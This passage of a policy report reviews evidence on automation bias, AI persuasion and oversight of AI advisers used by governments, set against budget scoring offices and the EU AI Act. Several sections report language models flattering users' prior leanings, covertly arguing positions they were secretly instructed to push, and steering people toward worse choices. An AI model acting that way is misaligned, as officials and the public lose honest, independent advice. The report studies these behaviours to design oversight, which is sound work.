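None of the experiments found automation bias, since citizens followed the algorithm about as often as the consultants, and civil servants followed it less. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan name. That evidence is fairly weak, because the effect is statistically significant only if one assumes its direction in advance. Most of the effect also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group, the share who dismissed the teacher rose from 6.2 to 12.9 per cent when the teacher had a Moroccan name, compared with a rise from 10.6 to 11.6 per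 cent among those with the algorithm.

The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of possible benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made them alert to discrimination and to faulty algorithms. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was small enough to be due to chance. If the scandal explains the result, officials' caution may fade over time.

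In the experiments, people didn't defer to a machine more than to a human expert. But we can't tell whether they used the score sensibly, because nobody could say which teacher the board should have dismissed. If the score really was 95 per cent accurate, the large majority who ignored it may have been wrong. Participants also preferred a written account with reasons to a bare number. Language models can write such accounts, so these results may not apply to them.

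Other research has found that people who use risk scores follow them selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a study of Kentucky courts, where judges tended to accept low scores for white defendants but override similar scores for black defendants.

### West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which they thought came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the advice was wrong.

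Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice, and allowing for differences such as age and skill, the researchers estimated that 8 per cent of cadets and 18 per cent of the public would follow it.

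Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they report 1,592 rounds for the public. That is roughly the number of all easy rounds with AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, AI advice in about 45 per cent of them). The count therefore seems to include people who were already right and had nothing to change because the AI agreed with them.

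The difference between the groups is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in decision-making and AI helped. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of their practice answers right, against 52 per cent for the public. The public were barely doing better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for this. Another possible cause is that the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three more years of news about AI. One result does suggest that the cadets judged well when to trust the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that it had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

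### Faulty scores in a child-welfare office

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-abuse hotline staff a computer-generated risk score from 1 to 20 for each child. Staff used the score, along with the call and the family's records, to decide whether to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the system labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

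A software fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with those the system should have shown. Among cases displayed with a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. They had good reason to treat the two groups differently, since investigators decided that the family needed services in more than half of the underrated cases but only 15 per cent of the others.

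Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases with the "mandatory" label and 57 per cent of those that had it by mistake. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear tendency to drop overrated cases. They did follow the system to some extent, since the share of cases deserving the label that they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent once they had the scores.

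This is some of the best evidence against widespread automation bias, because these were working officials making serious decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues point to conditions that probably helped. Staff could still read the original records, which contained the correct information, and they had learned to do the job before the score existed. New recruits might not have the same skill. The score also came without an explanation, and a plausible explanation might have discouraged staff from reading the records. One limit of the study is that it judges most decisions against the model's corrected score, which could itself be wrong about a child.

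### When people do follow wrong advice

In other studies, people trusted AI advice more than it deserved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were more accurate when its answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

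Language models usually explain their answers, but the explanations don't reliably help people decide which answers to trust. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the text cited sources or when the explanation visibly contradicted itself. Officials are therefore safer with a briefing whose sources they can check than with one that only sounds well argued.

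Trust in AI advice may also grow with habit. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people in his own research relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Most experiments last less than an hour, so they would miss this effect.

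Some people give their own judgment considerable weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 people made forecasts for a municipal task, received AI advice, and then revised their forecasts. When they had recommendations from two AI systems, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first guess. Whether that was too much or too little depends on how accurate their guesses were.

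The few studies of officials using language models provide little evidence so far about policy decisions. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on American food aid, mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when its answers were accurate. *GenAI*, a study of whether Italian policymakers value AI-written summaries of research, has no public draft yet.

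A language model can also create a new kind of selective adherence by adjusting its advice to the person asking. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people each worked on ten of thirty decisions, including whether to support a public policy. They stated their initial leaning before consulting a language model, and its advice was disproportionately sympathetic to that leaning. A minister who tells a chatbot she favours a reform may therefore get a good case for it and mistake this for independent support.

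### Why better advice can lead to less checking

Economists can explain why people stop checking advice without assuming a psychological bias. Checking takes effort, and it finds fewer errors as the adviser improves. Suppose that checking a piece of advice takes an official one hour and always reveals any error, and that an undetected error takes 20 hours to repair (invented figures). If the adviser is wrong 10 per cent of the time, checking saves two hours of repairs on average, so it is worth the hour. If the adviser is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, checking saves just 24 minutes, so it isn't. An official who therefore stops checking the better adviser misses errors in 2 per cent of cases instead of none, but spends less time overall on checking and repairs.

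This is efficient only if the official bears the losses from errors. If claimants or taxpayers bear three quarters of them, checking the worse adviser saves the official only half an hour, and the official won't check either adviser. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that people are less prone to automation bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions, as we would expect from this reasoning.

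In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested how people and AI should share the work of fact-checking. They paid about 1,500 Americans to judge whether statements were true with the help of GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in 2024. Participants saw the probability that each statement was true, based on the model's assessment. They spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the model was certain than when it put the probability at 50 per cent.

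The larger problem was that people trusted the model too little. When the model was fairly confident, they would have done better to copy it. Agarwal and colleagues trace this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own knowledge. For example, 29 per cent of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. However, when the model rated true and false as equally likely, people were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the model.

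The researchers used these results to predict how often different arrangements would give the right answer.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides where it is confident, people decide the rest without help | 74.8% |
| AI decides where it is confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |

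The results of a second experiment with new participants were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. People and AI did better when they divided the cases than when they worked on each one together. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best arrangement would still assign some cases to people, but their decisions would add almost nothing to accuracy.

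The method's main condition is that a person's chance of being right depends only on the probability that the AI's message conveys, not on the wording or the mix of cases behind the number. If the AI reports a 70 per cent chance for a group of statements, people must do equally well whether it is 70 per cent sure of each one or 50 per cent sure of half of them and 90 per cent sure of the rest.

The condition fails if the AI's wording sways people, or if they have much the same information as the AI. Suppose an official has exactly the same information. If the AI gives "50 per cent" because it has no idea, the official has no idea either, and is right half the time. If it gives "50 per cent" for a batch of statements because it can tell which half are true, the official can tell too, and is always right. In the experiment, people's judgments had little in common with the model's, and the condition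 held well enough.

The finding that an AI system should decide the cases it is confident about doesn't carry over to advice on policy reforms. The method needs many past cases with known answers to show how reliable the AI's confidence is, and no such record exists for predictions about reforms. A language model also usually gives officials paragraphs of argument instead of a single probability, and its advice may draw on the same official reports that the officials have read.

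### Persuasion

An adviser can also change what officials want. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and the University of Oxford compared AI with skilled human persuaders (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes.

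AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. The debaters raised it by 8 points, professional canvassers by 7, and ordinary people by 5. Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had outperformed them made no clear difference. In a separate test with real money, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

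AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent nearly 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI system write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. People could barely tell which partners had made more false claims.

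A long, fact-filled AI briefing may therefore convince an official because of its length, and feeling well informed afterwards is a poor sign that the briefing was accurate. Only about 2 points of AI's effect remained five to ten months later, but a cabinet may decide within days of reading a briefing. The people in the experiments were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and ministers may be harder to persuade. But knowledge gave only limited protection, since AI still beat human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

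Telling people that an adviser has a conflict of interest may not help much either. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two investment funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share who chose correctly by almost 30 percentage points. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome did not reduce its influence. Human advisers with a financial incentive steered people significantly less.

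Covert persuasion in everyday use seems much weaker than open argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no vote, too little to distinguish from no change. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

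The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade users. It raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, usually in a sentence or two, and 40 per cent of users never saw the subject mentioned. People who saw more of the arguments were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the unmodified version.

An official who asks an AI adviser about a reform has already raised the subject, so a lack of opportunities to persuade would not protect them. A smaller test in the same study is closer to this situation. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a deliberately favourable view and others a balanced one. The slanted version moved opinion about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert arguments, but only about half as much as the open argument on basic income. More than half of the effect remained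 three weeks later. A slanted adviser could therefore influence officials without openly arguing for anything, if they ask it about a subject on which it is slanted.

### From one case to one reform

Most of these experiments concern a single teacher, aircraft, call or statement. Someone usually knows the right answer, and people make many similar decisions in a short time. A cabinet chooses a reform once, over weeks or months, and may never learn whether the advice was right. No experiment described here tested ministers or legislators on such a choice. The closest participants were the Dutch civil servants, who were deciding which teacher to dismiss.

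Ministers are less likely than laboratory subjects to trust AI advice blindly, because they have other advisers, rival departments and opponents who want to find mistakes, and they have to defend their decisions in public. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks such as diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, and algorithm aversion in predictions about the future. An estimate of what a reform will do is a prediction of this second kind. Politicians have also often dismissed official estimates they disliked while quoting others from the same office, so selective adherence is probably the greater danger among ministers. An AI adviser that leans towards what they already think would make it worse.

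Automation bias is more likely among the staff who prepare the decision. They may sort thousands of consultation replies, check a bill clause by clause, or accept an AI system's suggested assumption about take-up. These tasks resemble the experiments more closely, because people do them quickly and repeatedly, and each seems too small to be worth checking. A mistake made at this stage may already be part of an estimate that everyone accepts by the time a minister sees it.

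Errors also affect more people when the advice concerns a whole policy. If hotline staff follow a wrong score in 4 per cent of 1,000 cases, they mishandle 40 of them, whereas a single wrong assumption about a reform affects every household the reform covers. Rival departments and opposition parties are less likely to catch the mistake if they all consult the same AI system, because they may repeat it.

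## Which lessons from official models apply to AI advisers?

Scoring offices often get estimates wrong, but they work under conditions that help other people find the errors. Few of these conditions exist when an official uses a chatbot. A ministry could create some of them easily, others only with effort, and others not for several years.

### What a scoring office has and a chatbot lacks

Scoring offices such as the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) answer a fixed question. The CBO normally compares a bill with current law over ten years, so legislators can compare the costs of two bills. A chatbot answers whatever the official types, and if the official names no baseline, its answer will rest on one that nobody chose. The choice of baseline can decide the result, as the Senate's 2025 tax bill showed. A ministry can solve this with a standard form that gives the text of the reform, the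 baseline and the years, but only if a minister who wants a low estimate can't rewrite the form.

Published methods let outsiders check the work. For a 2023 bill on railway safety, CBO assumed about 80 spills of hazardous materials a year at an average cost of $230,000, or roughly $18 million a year. A reader who expects 120 spills can work out that they would cost about $28 million. CBO's transparency report of April 2026 lists 25 public code collections, including its tariff model and the program that evaluates its budget projections, though CBO keeps its work on unpublished proposals confidential. Some AI companies publish a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, but nobody can tell from them why the model assumed that 40 per cent of people would claim a benefit. The best remedy is to have the AI system write an ordinary microsimulation to produce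 the estimate, and to publish the code and its assumptions so that anyone can run it.

CBO's staff also have to explain their results to people who dislike those results. In 2025 the director met more than a hundred members of Congress, and the agency published answers to 37 written questions from hearings. A chatbot will answer far more questions, at any hour. But when it explains a number, it generates new text, which may not describe how it arrived at the number. An analyst who has run the model can say which assumption drives the result, and will have to defend that answer next year.

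The rule against recommendations is harder to copy. A ministry can tell an AI system to stick to the evidence, but small tests by Marsh's group show how this can fail. They gave a chatbot two invented emails about a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation, one from the office of a Social Democrat who wanted strong rules and one from the office of Friedrich Merz, who feared the burden on companies. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot told the first office that the evidence supported strong regulation and the second that it supported caution, each time with "medium" confidence. In another test, a chatbot rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt credited it to a university institute, and at 0.58 when the prompt credited it to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously when it comes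 from a former critic. Marsh's group also found cases in which such changes to the prompt made no difference.

An AI adviser's independence from the people it advises also depends on who controls the system. British and Dutch ministers can't dictate their forecasters' methods, but a ministry that runs its own AI adviser writes the system's instructions and can repeat a question until it likes the answer. Congressional staff already resubmit bills to CBO with small changes, though each request takes up analysts' time. If each answer from an AI system independently has an even chance of being too low, a ministry that asks five times has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one low answer, which it could publish. A scoring office or national audit office could instead run the system and keep every answer.

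Rival estimates have exposed errors that the original team missed, as when CBO's own model showed that TRIM2 was predicting implausible take-up. Getting a second AI opinion takes minutes, but it helps only if the two systems make different mistakes. AI systems have learned from much of the same text, and a few companies supply many governments. Marsh reports that the British Ministry of Justice arranged access to ChatGPT for 2,500 civil servants, that the Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini, and that the Swiss government's chatbot runs on a model from Meta. A useful rival estimate needs different data or a different method, such as an official microsimulation.

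A record of past estimates will take longest to build. No AI adviser appears to have one for enacted reforms, and companies replace their models so often that the system behind a prediction may be gone before anyone knows what the reform cost. CBO replaces its models too, but it used what it learned from overestimating the insurance mandate's effect when it built its next model. A ministry could do the same if it kept its own archive of prompts, code and results instead of leaving this to the supplier.

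### Differences that remain

Legislators benefit from knowing when a scoring office can't estimate a bill's effects in time for a vote. Senator John McCain opposed the last bill to repeal the Affordable Care Act partly because it had no estimate. A chatbot would have produced a figure within minutes, whether or not there was any basis for one, and senators might then have voted without realising that nobody knew the bill's effects.

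An AI adviser can also produce an estimate, recommend an option and write a speech defending it in a single conversation. In experiments, AI changed people's minds more than expert human persuaders did. An official convinced by an AI adviser may find it hard to tell how much the estimate persuaded them and how much the argument around it did.

American agencies have used models from private organisations since the 1970s, but those models covered a few programmes each, and reviewers could examine their components, as they did with TRIM2. A company whose system advises many governments on every subject can spread one mistake to all of them in a single update. The company may also have a stake in the answer, most obviously when a ministry asks how strictly to regulate AI.

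### The case for AI advisers

The opposite view is that AI advisers could help people who can't get an official estimate now. British law shuts out opposition parties, and some governments have no scoring office. An AI system that builds and runs microsimulations could give an opposition party, a city council or a charity an estimate of its own proposal when it would often otherwise have none.

AI could also expose assumptions that experts take for granted. It can read a long program, list every number an analyst chose by judgment, and change each in turn to see which ones affect the results. Sarin's test of the capital gains elasticity did this by hand for a single number.

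AI could let analysts run hundreds of models instead of one. The TRIM2 experiment took too much staff time to repeat routinely. An AI system could do most of the programming such an experiment needs while legislators are still debating the bill, so they would see how much the estimate varies between models before they vote.

This is a strong case for using AI to build and test models. It gives little support for relying on a chatbot that states a figure directly, because there is no program to vary. Wider access also has a drawback. CBO's estimates settle many arguments in Congress because both parties generally accept them, and they would settle fewer if every party had its own plausible estimate.

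### What the law requires

Retained judgment means that officials keep the ability and the authority to assess advice and to depart from it for reasons. The best-known legal rule on this is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to supply "high-risk" AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly.

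The rule doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

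Article 14 probably won't cover most policy advice even then. The European Commission's high-risk examples for benefits all concern decisions about individuals, such as a chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about one person's application. None is an estimate of a reform. Elsewhere, the Commission excludes general disaster forecasts that have no link to sending emergency crews. By the same reasoning, a system that estimates the effect of cutting a benefit for a million families is not high-risk, although one that helps to refuse a single family that benefit is. A weaker duty does apply to ministries that use AI advisers. Organisations that use AI once had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but since the July amendment they need only take measures to support that understanding.

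Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that Article 14 will do much about automation bias even where the article applies. The company that supplies a system must make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but the bias arises among the people who use the system and depends partly on their motivation and workplace. Organisations that use these systems must appoint competent overseers, but the awareness duty doesn't bind them. A regulator would also struggle to prove that an official relied too much on a system when nobody knows what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

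Benjamin Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people can't do what most of these policies expect. They miss the algorithm's mistakes, and they often override it when it is right. These policies can do harm by making faulty systems look safe and letting agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead.

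Green's evidence comes from decisions about individuals, where overseers handle many cases quickly. Analysts who check the cost of a reform have one case and often several weeks, so they can examine it much more closely, but they get far less practice. The Allegheny hotline workers, who caught many faulty risk scores, are a partial counterexample to Green, though their working conditions helped them. His demand for evidence that oversight works makes sense for policy advice too. A ministry could plant errors in AI-written estimates and count how many its analysts find. Spatola wants agencies to test oversight again after staff have used a system for some time, since habit may make them less alert.

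### Proposals for keeping judgment with officials

Compulsory later review has the best evidence, since Metz and colleagues found that official forecasts improved after countries set up independent budget bodies. That evidence is about whole budgets, which anyone can compare with the accounts. Reviewing a single reform works best when the accounts list its payments separately.

There is also good evidence for keeping staff who can redo the analysis, since analysts with their own model caught TRIM2's error. This is the most expensive proposal because those analysts need regular practice. A ministry that saves money by replacing them with an AI system loses the people who could tell when the system is wrong.

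Officials could record their own view before they see the advice. Green's review found that this can help. It would also let researchers test later whether officials did better when they departed from the advice, as the Romers did with the Federal Reserve's forecasts. Officials shouldn't show this view to the AI system, because language models tend to lean towards what the user already thinks. People often trust their first guess too much, so the record is better used for comparison than as a position to defend.

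Written reasons are easy to require, but Green thinks their effect still needs testing. If officials have to give reasons only when they depart from the advice, following it becomes the easy choice, as may have happened with the "mandatory" label in Allegheny County. Marsh proposes that officials show how they challenged or accepted an AI system's choices, so they would have to explain themselves in both cases. He also asks whether such records change behaviour or only create paperwork.

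A log of the times officials overrode an AI system's estimates is of little use for judging one minister, who makes too few decisions. Pooled across a department over ten years, it could show whether officials tend to raise or lower estimates, and whether the raised or the lowered estimates were closer to the actual outcomes. The log should include every answer the AI system gave, so that a ministry can't hide the ones it didn't like.

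An AI adviser would give a range instead of the single figure that CBO publishes. An AI system can write "between $3 billion and $4 billion" without calculating anything, so the range should come from running the model with different assumptions. Even then, the range can be too narrow, as the TRIM2 experiment showed.

### A minister and a wrong take-up assumption

Suppose a minister wants to raise the invented benefit's maximum payment from $6,000 to $8,000 and can spend $3.5 billion. Her AI adviser puts the cost at $3.2 billion. It assumes that 40 per cent of the million newly eligible households will claim their $1,000, because 40 per cent claimed under an old scheme with a long application form. But under this bill the tax office would pay those households automatically, so 90 per cent would get the money and the cost would be $3.7 billion.

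| Check | Would it catch the error before the vote? |
|---|---|
| Comparing the baseline run with official records | No, because these households couldn't claim before and aren't in the records |
| Asking the same AI system again | Probably not, since it may use the same old scheme |
| Asking a different AI system | Only if it finds better evidence |
| Getting an estimate from a scoring office | Probably, because its analysts would make their own take-up assumption |
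| Recording the minister's guess at the total cost | No, since "three to four billion" fits both figures |
| Recording an analyst's guess at take-up | Yes, if the analyst has read the bill |
| Giving written reasons for accepting the estimate | Only if the form asks about take-up |
| Keeping a log of overrides | No, though it would help a later review |
| Reviewing payments after a year | No, but it would find the error then |

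Giving a range of costs might catch the problem or might make things worse, depending on which take-up rates analysts test. If they vary take-up from 20 to 60 per cent, the cost runs from $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion, and the minister concludes that she is safe. If they vary it from 20 to 100 per cent, the cost reaches $3.8 billion.

The simplest check is to work out how high take-up would have to be for the reform to exceed its $3.5 billion limit. Existing claimants account for $2.8 billion of the cost, and each 10 per cent of the new households adds $0.1 billion, so the reform goes over the limit when take-up passes 70 per cent. The minister then needs to know only whether take-up could be higher than that, and an official who knows that the payments are automatic can tell her that it could. Her staff should also keep the limit out of the prompt, since a system that tends to please its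 user might otherwise choose assumptions that keep the cost below it.

If every check fails, the first year's records will show payments to 900,000 new households instead of 400,000. The bill could set out in advance what happens then. Cutting the new households' payment from $1,000 to about $780 would bring the cost back to $3.5 billion.
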